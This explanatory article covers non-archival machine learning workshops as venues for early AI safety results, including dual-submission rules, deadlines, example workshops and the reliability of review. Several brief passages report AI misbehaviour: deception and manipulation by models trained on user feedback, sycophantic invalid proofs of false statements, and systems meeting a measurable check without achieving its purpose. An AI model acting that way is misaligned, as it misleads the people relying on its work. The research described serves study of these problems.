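# Non-archival machine learning workshops as a venue for early AI safety results

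## What "non-archival" means and what the conference rules allow

Non-archival workshops are one-day research meetings that run alongside the large machine learning conferences. Their organisers review papers and present the accepted ones, usually as posters or short talks, but do not formally publish them. Authors can therefore submit the same work to a conference or journal later. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, use these workshops to get early results read and criticised.

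Whether that plan works depends on how the later venue defines a publication. Most machine learning venues are lenient, but computer vision conferences are stricter, and an author who learns this late can lose the chance to publish there.

### How machine learning publishes

In machine learning, conference papers are as important as journal articles are in most sciences. The three annual meetings that matter most here are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each meeting includes a main conference, whose accepted papers the organisers publish in the proceedings, the official collection. Authors submit a complete paper of eight or nine pages, plus references and appendices, by a fixed deadline. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers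 do not learn each other's names. It is also slow. For its 2027 meeting, ICML lists a paper deadline of 22 January and decisions on 3 May. All three conferences run submissions and reviews through the website OpenReview, which often displays the papers as well.

Researchers can also share work outside this calendar. They can post a preprint, which is a paper made public without waiting for peer review, usually on the server arXiv. They can also submit to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which handles papers throughout the year.

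A workshop is a one-day meeting on one theme, attached to a conference but with its own organisers, call for papers and reviewers. Teams of researchers compete to run one by sending proposals to the conference. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues describe workshops as an informal place to discuss "work in progress and future directions". They ask organisers to recruit enough reviewers for every paper to get three reviews without anyone writing more than three. ICML also wants workshops to focus more on new ideas and open problems than the main conference does.

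### Archival, non-archival and dual submission

A non-archival venue accepts and displays papers without formally publishing them, while an archival venue puts them in formal proceedings or a journal, which counts as publication. The Alignment Journal, a new journal for mostly theoretical work on aligning AI with human values, is archival, so its articles are the "permanent, citable version of record" and authors cannot publish the same work in another journal or conference.

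A non-archival paper can still be public and permanent. ICLR treats the papers it rejects as non-archival, so authors may submit them elsewhere, but it keeps them all online with the authors' names attached. ICLR's guidelines call all submissions "archival for scientific purposes", meaning only that nobody can delete them. Whether authors can submit work elsewhere depends on whether a venue has formally published it, not on how long a copy stays online. For NeurIPS workshops, Zamzmi and colleagues let each workshop's organisers decide whether to show accepted papers on OpenReview, but the organisers must tell authors what they decide.

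Dual submission means sending the same or substantially similar work to two venues at once, or to one after another has published it. Archival venues forbid dual submission to other archival venues. CVPR, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, says it does this to publish only new work and to avoid having two sets of reviewers do the same job. Neither reason applies strongly to a workshop that publishes nothing and recruits its own reviewers, which is roughly why such workshops are exempt.

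### The 2026 rules at NeurIPS and ICML

Zamzmi and colleagues write that "all NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival," so none appear in proceedings. This written rule looks recent. Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues did not include it in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2023*, nor did Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025*. Both groups asked organisers only to "note the archival status of their submissions", which makes little sense unless the status could vary between workshops. The practical change is probably small, since individual NeurIPS workshops were declaring themselves non-archival years earlier, but authors can now point to one sentence that covers every workshop at the conference.

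The main conference's handbook has a matching rule that "dual submissions to nonarchival workshops are permitted" (NeurIPS, 2026). The rule sets no time limit, whichever submission comes first. A paper may go to a workshop first and to NeurIPS a year later, or be under review at both in the same month.

This creates a problem for double-blind review, because a reviewer may have talked to the author at the workshop poster. NeurIPS tells reviewers that work from non-archival workshops is allowed and instructs them, "to maintain anonymity, do not mention the workshop paper in your review." A reviewer who already knows the author's name will still know it, but the instruction keeps the name from spreading to the other reviewers, who could find the workshop version in seconds if someone mentioned it. It also makes it hard for a reviewer to mark a paper down for lack of novelty because of its own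 workshop version.

NeurIPS treats preprints similarly. It does not reject a submission because a preprint names its authors, and reviewers should not search for one. Authors may not label the public version as under review at NeurIPS, and NeurIPS warns that it may treat "aggressive advertising" of a submission as a breach of anonymity. This presumably allows a workshop talk but might rule out a publicity campaign during the review period.

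ICML bars papers that are identical or substantially similar to work that another conference or journal has published or accepted, or is considering at the same time. It exempts submissions that "have been or are being presented at workshops without published proceedings". The exemption therefore depends on whether the workshop publishes proceedings, however the workshop describes itself. Authors may also post preprints and give talks while ICML reviews the paper, as long as they do not advertise it as an ICML submission. If a version with their names is online, the anonymous submission must not refer to it.

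### What stays forbidden

The ban on submitting a paper to two archival venues at once still applies. An author with a paper under review at NeurIPS may not send it to another archival venue until NeurIPS has decided. NeurIPS can desk-reject a paper for this (reject it regardless of its reviews) at any point up to the final programme. ICML reserves the right to remove an offending paper from the proceedings even after publication.

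Thin slicing, the splitting of one piece of work into several very similar papers, is the other offence, and ICML tightened its policy on it in 2026. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain of authors who submit many papers "with small variations on the same theme", which they think generative AI has made worse. Under the policy, each of an author's submissions counts as prior work for the others. Authors must cite and discuss related submissions in the main text and attach anonymous copies. If a paper breaks the policy, ICML may reject every submission by any of its authors, including those of a group leader who did not know about the violation.

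A workshop paper and its later conference version are not thin slices in this sense, because only one of them becomes a publication. The risk arises when a research group places three short papers from one project at three workshops and then tries to expand each into a separate conference submission. The workshops would not object, but ICML's chairs might, and the most senior co-author would then have the most to lose.

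### From conference back to workshop

The rules are less permissive about taking a published paper to a workshop. Zamzmi and colleagues write that NeurIPS workshops "are not a venue for work that has been previously published" at machine learning conferences or in related fields. Papers from the main NeurIPS conference should not reappear at a workshop, even in an invited talk, and organisers must explain in their proposals how they will discourage finished work. Lin and colleagues used the same wording in 2023, and Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues repeated it in 2025. On a plain reading, an author whose paper is accepted by both the main NeurIPS conference and a NeurIPS workshop should withdraw it from the workshop.

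ICML has no such rule. Its call for workshop proposals doesn't mention published papers or archival status, so organisers decide both. In *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), an email announcing the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, the organisers described their meeting on the internal workings of neural networks as non-archival. They welcomed unpublished work, papers under review at NeurIPS and papers already accepted to ICML's main conference. The AI for Science workshop's *Call for Papers* for the same conference also invited recently published journal articles.

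NeurIPS protects workshop time for discussing unfinished work, while the interpretability organisers seem to care more about bringing together the people and results of one subfield, whatever stage the results have reached. Both welcome early results, so the difference matters mainly to researchers whose papers are already out.

### Other venues draw the line elsewhere

ICLR's rules are similar to ICML's. Its 2027 guidelines exempt workshop papers and anything posted on sites without peer review, such as arXiv. ICLR defines workshops as "venues that do not have publication proceedings".

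TMLR is stricter than the conferences about published work. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* prohibits any reuse of text, figures or results from another archival, peer-reviewed venue. It also excludes expanded versions of conference papers, which many journals accept. TMLR allows overlap with an author's earlier workshop paper if the workshop was "publicly declared, in writing, to be non-archival". The 2026 guidance now supplies that declaration for NeurIPS workshops. Authors at ICML workshops depend on the workshop's own website, so a saved copy of the page is useful evidence.

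The Alignment Journal will consider work that has appeared in a more limited form at a workshop or conference, but it expects the new version to go much deeper. Adding proofs that the first version left out is not enough. Authors must disclose the earlier version, link to it and explain the differences. The journal also requires a public preprint with the authors' names on it, so submissions can't be anonymous.

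Computer vision is the main exception. CVPR counts any written work longer than four pages, excluding references, as a publication if it was peer reviewed and accepted, even if it doesn't appear in proceedings and the organisers call it non-archival. CVPR therefore treats a six-page NeurIPS workshop paper as a prior publication, although NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and TMLR treat it as non-archival. CVPR also forbids authors to submit such a paper to a workshop while CVPR is reviewing a submission that overlaps with it by 20 per cent or more. WACV, the Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision, uses the same definition of a publication in its 2027 guidelines. A safety researcher who works on image models and might later submit to a vision conference can avoid this problem by keeping the workshop paper to four pages. Preprints of any length do not count as publications, because they have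 not been accepted through peer review.

Many workshops in natural language processing, by contrast, publish proceedings. "ACL workshops are traditionally archival," according to the *Submission Policy* of the MML Workshop, referring to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). That workshop added a non-archival track so that authors could also submit their work elsewhere. The proceedings of one ACL 2025 workshop, on African languages, contain 29 papers (Post, 2025). The NLLP Workshop, which covers legal language, asks for unpublished research in its 2026 *CfP* and promises to publish proceedings in the ACL Anthology, the field's public archive.

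If a paper appears at an archival workshop, ICML would treat a later submission of the same work as a duplicate, and TMLR would not let its authors reuse even a figure. Parallel submission is also banned. ACL SRW's *Important Dates* states that a paper under review at the ACL main conference may not be submitted to another archival venue, including ACL's own student workshop.

Many of these workshops let authors choose whether their paper is archival, which determines whether the result can still go to a main conference. ACL's *Student Research Workshop* offers both options for every 2026 submission. The *paper submission* page for the HCV Workshop at the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision describes two tracks with separate rules.

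### One result, from July 2026 to May 2027

Suppose a researcher finishes a small safety result in July 2026. The NeurIPS main conference has stopped taking papers for the year, but workshop calls for papers start to appear soon after 11 July, when NeurIPS tells organisers whether it has accepted their proposals. The researcher may post a preprint at once and may give talks. They cannot submit to a workshop that a close colleague is running, because Zamzmi and colleagues exclude anyone with a personal conflict of interest, such as an organiser's own PhD student.

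The suggested deadline for workshop papers is 29 August, though individual workshops can choose another date. Authors may submit work in progress, and they may send the same paper to more than one workshop if the calls for papers allow it. They should not submit a paper that a machine learning conference has already published. Authors who plan to submit the work to CVPR later should keep the workshop paper to four pages.

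A second option is to submit the full paper to ICLR in September, which the author may do while the workshop is still considering it. ICLR gives 25 September as its paper deadline and 16 December for decisions, but its author guidelines list dates about a week earlier, so it is safer to plan around the earlier ones. After submitting, the author may not send the paper to any other archival venue, including TMLR, until ICLR decides.

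Every NeurIPS workshop must tell contributors by 29 September whether their work has been accepted. Neither decision publishes the paper, so rejected authors lose nothing. Those accepted get a place on the programme and may keep revising.

The workshops take place on 11 and 12 December in Sydney and on 12 and 13 December in Paris and Atlanta. The author presents the work and collects objections. If the author also submitted the paper to ICLR, the decision comes a few days later. If ICLR accepts the paper, the author may not submit it to ICML. The author can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, although the ICLR version and its reviews stay online under the author's name.

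The next conference deadline is ICML's. For 2027, abstracts are due on 14 January and full papers on 22 January, earlier than the previous cycle's deadline of 28 January. That leaves just under six weeks after the last workshop day, including the winter holidays, to act on feedback. ICML says its 2027 call for papers will follow soon, so the rest of this example assumes that the 2026 rules carry over. They probably will, since the NeurIPS and ICLR rules closely agree with them, but the author should read the new call before relying on that assumption.

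Under those rules, the author may submit the workshop paper to ICML unchanged or in a longer version. No authors can be added after the abstract deadline, so a collaborator from the workshop has to join by 14 January. The submission must be anonymous and must not refer to a version that names its authors. Between 22 January and the decision on 3 May, the author may present the work at other workshops without proceedings, but may not submit it to another conference or journal or announce that it is under review at ICML. If ICML accepts the paper, a NeurIPS workshop in December 2027 should reject it under the present guidance, but an ICML workshop in August could still accept it if its organisers wished.

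## The case for taking early safety results to a workshop

Non-archival workshops let authors present unfinished work and still publish it later. The main argument for them is that people who know the subject read a result and argue about it while its authors can still change it. Supporters also value the deadline, which pushes authors to write up their work, and the contact with researchers who don't think of themselves as working on safety.

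Workshop calls and programmes show who reviews the papers, how fast they decide and how much of the day goes to discussion. It is much harder to know how often a workshop comment improves a paper.

### Comments while the work can still change

*What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, a note Jagielski wrote for a student, describes common practice in machine learning privacy and security. Researchers most often submit preliminary work to a workshop and a full version to a conference later. They do this to get early feedback or as "an excuse to go to a conference". The second motive matters too, since a newcomer with a poster has a reason to attend and something to talk about.

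Workshop reviewers are closer to the subject than a main conference can guarantee. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked anyone who had written a paper in the field to help with reviewing. SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language models, keeps separate pools of reviewers for technical papers and for papers from philosophy, law and policy. In its 2024 call for papers, SoLaR promised that each submission would have at least two reviewers and that authors would receive their reviews. These reviewers know the literature, though that does not by itself make their reviews reliable.

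Workshops also return decisions quickly. In 2024, SoLaR and the interpretability workshop each allowed 25 days between the submission deadline and decisions. The interpretability workshop allowed 35 days in 2026. ICML's main conference will take more than three months to decide on its 2027 submissions.

Much of a workshop's value is supposed to come on the day. In the *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026) ask for seven to nine hours of sessions with "considerable free time between the sessions for individual exchange". In their guidance for proposals, they warn organisers against filling the day with invited talks and ask for more time for posters and open discussion. The interpretability workshop at ICML 2024 had two poster sessions and a panel, each an hour long.

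Workshop feedback may arrive too late for the next conference deadline. NeurIPS workshops meet about fifteen weeks after their late-August submission deadline, and their decisions may come after ICLR's paper deadline in September. An author who submits the same paper to a NeurIPS workshop and to ICLR may therefore have no comments before the ICLR deadline, though the comments will arrive in time for ICML's deadline in January. ICML's July workshops are better timed for an author aiming for ICLR.

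A deadline in late August also suits people on short projects. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gave its summer 2024 participants a ten-week research phase. NeurIPS workshops accepted one of the resulting studies, on manipulation and deception by language models trained on user feedback. A four- or five-page workshop paper is a more realistic target for ten weeks of work than a full conference paper.

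### Bringing safety to machine learning researchers

The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 set out to recruit as well as to review. Its organisers believed it was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to discuss existential risk from AI explicitly. Their call covered four areas, which the ML Safety Newsletter described:

- robustness, or resilience to adversaries and unusual situations
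- monitoring, which includes detecting misuse and finding unexpected behaviour in models
- alignment, or building models that safely pursue human values that are hard to specify
- systemic safety, which uses machine learning against wider risks such as cyberattacks.

Many machine learning researchers already worked on robustness without any interest in existential risk. The organisers gave them a financial reason to consider it by offering $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that explained how their work related to catastrophic or existential risks. To win one of the latter prizes, authors had to engage with existing arguments about those risks. This benefit is separate from early feedback, and it went to the safety community at least as much as to the authors.

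Anwar, Krueger and colleagues (2024), who organised the workshop *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)*, tried to bring together two groups that already cared about harm from AI but often worked apart. These were the AI safety community and the fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics community, which has its own conferences. The organisers also wanted technical and policy researchers to talk to each other. They planned a panel on whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more general and more capable language models, a question on which the two communities could be expected to disagree.

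The workshop first ran at NeurIPS 2023, where Anwar and colleagues listed about fifty papers on the programme. Its twelve organisers included Samuel Bowman, who works on AI safety, and Su Lin Blodgett, known for research on bias in language technology. The 2024 call limited papers to five pages, excluding references, and invited position papers, policy papers and work in progress. Scientific papers could be under review at NeurIPS or ICLR but could not have appeared at an archival venue. Non-scientific papers could already have appeared at an archival venue outside mainstream machine learning, so a lawyer could bring a published article to an audience that might not otherwise have seen it.

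In 2025 SoLaR moved to the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in Montreal, and its call kept the page limit and the two tracks. SoLaR (2025) announced invited talks reflecting both sides of the workshop, with Yulia Tsvetkov speaking on the safety and ethics of AI agents in health and David Duvenaud on institutions and states seeking power after artificial general intelligence arrives.

SoLaR is not on the 2026 workshop lists of ICML or NeurIPS, though a different conference hosted it last. The nearest substitute on both lists is Trustworthy AI for Good (AI4GOOD, 2026). Its organisers want to connect researchers in AI safety, social good and policy. They focus less on fairness than SoLaR did and more on how AI use affects whole populations.

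### Giving a new field somewhere to meet

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what algorithms a neural network has learned, based on its internal parts. Much of the early work appeared outside academic venues. When ICML accepted a workshop on the subject for 2024, the organiser Neel Nanda called the acceptance "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), Nanda also described the workshop as a chance for "field building and sharing recent progress".

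The seven organisers came from universities including Oxford, Tel Aviv, Berkeley and MIT, and from Google DeepMind. They complained that researchers in industry and academia were working in separate circles, with slightly different notation and terminology for the same things. A workshop can plausibly help with this, because people explaining posters to each other soon find out that they use a word differently.

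The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) allowed submissions of four or eight pages and accepted 93 papers. Its call also invited negative results, software, datasets, tutorials and clear explanations of poorly understood concepts. Main conferences tend to favor new methods or findings, so the workshop was probably the best peer-reviewed outlet for some of these contributions.

The second edition, at NeurIPS 2025, took papers of four or nine pages and drew more than 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nanda was again an organiser, alongside Martin Wattenberg, Sarah Wiegreffe and others (NeurIPS, 2025). For the third, at ICML 2026 in Seoul, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno built the programme around a dispute between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". Roughly, the ambitious approach aims to reverse-engineer networks fully,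 while the pragmatic one accepts whatever helps with a practical problem.

The workshop has become more open to finished work as it has grown. In 2024 the organisers refused papers that a conference or journal had already accepted, but in 2026 they welcomed papers from ICML's main conference. This helps specialists see the field's recent work in one place, but early results may now have to compete with polished ones for attention.

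Technical AI governance, a younger field, has a similar need. It covers tools and analysis for governing AI, such as evaluations, safeguards and controls on access. Soder and Wei argued in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* that the field "lacks a consistent, dedicated venue for sharing research". The first workshop ran at ICML 2025 and the second at ICML 2026.

Six papers at the second edition came from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to restrict AI training, and they show why such work needs technical readers. In one, Robi Rahman used published experiments to simulate whether developers could escape limits on computing power by spreading a training run across many small sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports that a developer could pass the highest threshold now in regulation, 10^26 operations,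 with less than $4 billion of hardware in sites too small to trigger monitoring. If the simulation overestimates how well distributed training works, the policy conclusion is weaker, and machine learning engineers are the people most likely to notice the error.

Naci Cankaya won the workshop's best paper award for work on a different part of the problem. An inspector who wants to know what a data centre is running could repeat some of its computations and compare the results. But chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the inspector would have to accept approximate matches, and a cheat could hide information in the small differences. Cankaya showed that most of this apparent randomness comes from how a developer arranges hardware and software. An inspector who knows those details can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, even without identical hardware.

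Other papers in the group were closer to proposals. Aaron Scher examined more than 20 ways for states to verify restrictions on AI research, including reviews of training code and protection for whistleblowers. Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a classifier that recognises AI training from a chip's memory use, power consumption and similar signals. They also described how to make classifiers that can catch disguised training. An audience of chip and training specialists could try to defeat those classifiers.

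### Safety questions at a mathematics workshop

An early safety result may also find good readers at a workshop that isn't about safety, such as MATH-AI, the Workshop on Mathematical Reasoning and AI. MATH-AI began at ICLR in 2021, moved to NeurIPS for its second edition, and holds its sixth in Atlanta in December 2026. Yang (2025), in *MATH-AI workshop @ NeurIPS 2025*, invited four-page non-archival papers on AI and mathematics, both formal and informal.

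MATH-AI is easy to confuse with ICML's AI for Math series, partly because MATH-AI (2024) listed that series' 2024 meeting among its own past workshops. The AI for Math Workshop (2026) was the third in the ICML series and focused on self-improving research agents. The two workshops meet about five months apart, so authors should check which call they are reading.

According to NeurIPS's *MATH-AI* page, the workshop's central question for 2026 is how AI agents can advance research while remaining "trustworthy partners for human mathematicians". One obstacle is a safety problem called sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. If a mathematician asks for a proof of a false statement, a trustworthy model would object, whereas a sycophantic one might write a persuasive but invalid proof. Mathematics is a good place to study sycophancy because researchers can establish that the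 statement is false, so they don't have to argue about whether the model should have agreed.

Translating a statement into formal language raises another problem. Proof-checking software can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a model could pass the check and still have proved the wrong thing. Safety researchers worry about the same gap elsewhere, when a system meets a measurable target without achieving its purpose.

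Reviewers at MATH-AI will know about proofs and provers, so they are well placed to find a flawed test problem. But the author may have to look elsewhere for comments on what the result implies for AI safety.

### What happens to the papers afterwards

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022), one of the best-known papers from the ML Safety Workshop, only partly fits the usual picture of a rough workshop paper that becomes a better conference paper. It studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model should answer "Mary". The paper traces this ability to a set of attention heads, components that move information between words. Broadly, some heads detect that John's name appears twice, others steer the model away from repeating it, and others copy the remaining name into the answer.

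They then tested the explanation by checking whether the chosen heads alone behaved like the full model, whether they had left out anything important, and whether every chosen head was needed. The results supported the explanation but also exposed gaps in it.

ICLR published *Interpretability in the Wild* in 2023, with small visible differences from the preprint posted on 1 November 2022. The preprint reports 26 heads in seven classes, found using methods based on causal interventions, in which researchers alter part of a model and watch what changes. The abstract of the ICLR version reports 28 heads, also in seven classes, and mentions projections as well as interventions. The count of 28 may be the earlier one, because a conference's public abstract can date from the original submission.

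The preprint was public a month before the NeurIPS workshops met that December. The paper was probably also under review at ICLR, whose deadlines usually fall in September. The workshop gave the paper a specialist audience, but readers had already had a chance to respond to the preprint.

Close timing of this kind is common. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* went to ICLR on 27 September 2024 and to a NeurIPS workshop on safe generative AI 16 days later. The paper reports that language models behaved less deceptively after being trained to represent themselves and others in more similar ways. The workshop came too late to shape the version sent to ICLR, but it could still bring comments for a later revision and a second set of readers.

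The full version of a workshop paper may take years to appear, if it appears at all. Jagielski mentions a 2020 workshop paper whose full version was still not online at the time of writing.

Some papers never get past a workshop. Authors may run out of time, lose interest after several rejections or find that another group has published first. Jagielski left one paper at a workshop because ChatGPT's release meant it needed more experiments to interest a conference. This is a real argument for workshops in a fast-moving field, because people who could use the result had already seen it by the time the authors stopped working on it. Jagielski also thinks some workshops, such as the security workshop AISec, are good enough to be a paper's only destination.

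Other authors bring a shorter version of a paper that a conference has already accepted or is reviewing, to reach a particular community. Jagielski sees this often at workshops such as GenLaw, on generative AI and law. The benefit for these authors is discussion of their next project, since the current paper is final or nearly final.

### Competition for workshop places

All of this depends on a suitable workshop existing in the year an author needs one. Organisers now face much stiffer competition than they did when the ML Safety Workshop ran in 2022. NeurIPS accepted 63 of 106 workshop proposals that year, or 59 per cent (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*). For 2026, it accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, or 22 per cent (NeurIPS, 2026).

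ICML was even more selective. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) report that they accepted 44 of 247 proposals, or 18 per cent. ICML had received about 150 the year before. They cut the field to about 70, all of which they thought would have made great workshops, then compared proposals on similar topics side by side. They admit that some final choices reflected their "personal taste as scientists". More than 60 proposals had some form of "agentic AI" in their titles, so a safety workshop on agents had many close competitors.

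Zamzmi and colleagues say that belonging to a series "neither helps nor hinders" a workshop proposal at NeurIPS, so a good record does not secure a place. Returning organisers must report their earlier submission, acceptance and attendance figures, add people who have not run the workshop before and explain what will be different. A workshop may have no more than eight organisers, so SoLaR's twelve-person teams from 2023 and 2024 would now be too large. ICML's chairs decided case by case whether to bring back an existing workshop or let a new group run one on the same topic.

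Organisers of accepted workshops still have to pay for much of the event. NeurIPS provides a room, basic equipment and five full conference registrations, but no travel money for speakers or organisers. In 2025, MATH-AI's organisers were looking for sponsors to fund travel grants.

The NeurIPS 2026 list has no workshop named ML Safety, SoLaR, Mechanistic Interpretability or Technical AI Governance Research. It does include Interpretability as a Science in Sydney, Foundations of Language Model Security in Paris and the third edition of Agents in the Wild, which covers the safety and security of AI agents. An author with an early interpretability result could still submit it to a workshop, but one with a different name and different organisers. It is safer to expect that some workshop will cover a popular safety topic than to count on a particular one. Authors can check the new list when NeurIPS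 releases it in July.

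## The case for preprints, forum posts or going straight to a conference

Many safety researchers skip workshops. Some think even a workshop takes too long, so they post their results online instead. Others doubt that workshop reviewers read closely enough to improve a paper or vouch for it. Some would hold back early results until the evidence is strong enough for a main conference.

### Speed and the forums

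Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Hobbhahn compares three months at the frontier of AI to "three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that people who expect artificial general intelligence within two years may feel they have no time to write papers at all.

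Many of these researchers post on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Transformer credits both with quick, detailed and good-faith discussion that traditional venues rarely offer. Preprints on arXiv are also fast, and reach machine learning researchers who don't read the forums. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, says people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference starts.

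Workshops are not much faster than the conferences Hobbhahn complains about, since discussion at a NeurIPS workshop starts about fifteen weeks after the deadline. That is a serious delay for a finding about a particular model, which its developer may have replaced by then. It matters less for a proof or a general method.

However, the delay affects only the discussion, because authors can post a paper online the day they finish it and submit it to a workshop the same week. NeurIPS says its rules aim to give authors "the date-stamp of a public preprint" while protecting double-blind review. Researchers who share Hobbhahn's complaint therefore have good reason to post early but little reason to avoid workshops. The other drawback is the time it takes to prepare a submission, but a four-page paper need not take much longer to write than a careful forum post.

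arXiv has obstacles of its own, especially for newcomers. Since 21 January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Previously, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. arXiv also asks for "complete final drafts", and its *Policies for specific content types* lists very short work and proposals for future research among the things it typically does not accept. Experienced researchers can have trouble too. Neel Nanda has described two rejections of the same forum post, the second after converting it to a standard academic format. Some early results may therefore get into a workshop more easily than onto arXiv.

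Authors who publish only on forums also miss readers from outside their own community. In a 2023 LessWrong post, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who helped organise SoLaR, listed three reasons that safety researchers outside academia tend to give for avoiding machine learning venues. The first was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The others were that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

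Slow publication isn't on the list. A short workshop paper is a reasonable way to learn the format, which partly answers the second reason. The first is more worrying, because close colleagues tend to have read the same things and share the same assumptions. Transformer reports that natural language processing researchers are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, who "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. People in a forum discussion won't catch this if none of them knows the earlier work.

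Forum posts can also put off the readers authors most need. Krueger wrote that some claims on LessWrong lead established academics to see its users as confident and ignorant. Outsiders can't easily join the Alignment Forum to argue back. New members must first earn the trust of existing ones, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

A workshop helps only if outsiders take part. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop recruits reviewers from people who publish in the field, many of whom probably read the same forums. SoLaR and MATH-AI are more likely to provide a reader who doesn't share the author's assumptions.

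### How much workshop review is worth

arXiv itself has taken a position on the quality of workshop reviews. In October 2025 it announced that authors of computer science review articles and position papers must show that a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted their work. A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting new results. Workshop acceptance does not qualify. In a Hacker News thread started by dw64 (2025), one commenter quoted arXiv's explanation that workshop review "generally does not meet the same standard of rigor of traditional peer review". The commenter disagreed, arguing that specialist workshops now often provide better reviews than conferences do, but gave no data.

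arXiv was mainly trying to stop a flood of papers written with AI. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, 404 Media reported, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv had never officially accepted review articles or position papers, but its moderators used to let some through. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social impacts of technology, are unaffected, according to The Decoder.

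The rule matters in AI safety because much of the field's writing consists of policy proposals or arguments about risks that have not yet occurred. SoLaR invited position papers, but acceptance there would not qualify such a paper for arXiv today. Some governance papers, such as Aaron Scher's survey of verification methods, might also count as reviews.

Position-paper authors can still use a forum or their own website, or submit to a peer-reviewed conference track such as the Position Paper Track that NeurIPS (2026) is running for a second year. Acceptance there should satisfy arXiv, though it takes months. In the meantime, a workshop is one of the few places where they can get comments from machine learning researchers, so the fact that arXiv gives little weight to workshop review may make them more dependent on workshops.

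An experiment in 2025 showed how low the bar for workshop acceptance can be. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, worked with university researchers on The AI Scientist-v2, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three papers written by the system to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR workshop on the limitations of deep learning. The reviewers knew that AI had written some of the workshop's 43 reviewed papers, but not which ones.

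*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and placed it in the top 45 per cent of submissions. The other two papers did not meet the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (Sakana AI, 2025) notes that they never did the final check, which could have led them to reject it.

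The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at ICLR's main conference. Lu and colleagues concluded that their system could not yet meet the standards of a top conference, or even consistently meet those of a workshop. They reviewed the three papers themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the experiment is now more useful as evidence about reviewing than about AI systems. The reviewers did not obviously make a mistake, since the system's developers also thought one paper was good enough. But when a workshop accepts 70 per cent of submissions, acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality.

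Main conferences are more selective, but their decisions are far from consistent. The best evidence comes from *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (2021). As the conference's programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues picked 10 per cent of submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the other. The table compares their results with those of a smaller experiment at NeurIPS in 2014.

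| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Chance that a second committee would reject an accepted paper | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Chance that a second committee would accept a rejected paper | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021, two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same set of papers. A paper that one committee accepted had about a 49 per cent chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15 per cent for a paper that one committee rejected. Acceptance at the main conference is therefore evidence of quality, but about half the accepted papers would have been different ones if NeurIPS had run the process again. The committees agreed even less about the best work. Each rejected more than half of the papers that the other had chosen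 for spotlights, a distinction above ordinary acceptance.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because many of the papers were borderline. The rate falls to 16 per cent if decisions that the committees marked as close aren't counted as disagreements. Some authors replied more fully to the committee that had given them higher scores, which may have pushed the two decisions further apart. But the result doesn't seem to be a fluke of one conference. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees using ICLR's review records and, for 2021, matched the 23 per cent that NeurIPS had found.

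Workshop review can resemble main conference review in form. *Generative AI for Education (GAIED)* (2024) describes a non-archival workshop that recruited more than 50 reviewers for 48 submissions. Review was double-blind, and every paper received at least three reviews. The workshop accepted 33 papers, or 69 per cent, so a workshop can review carefully and still accept most submissions.

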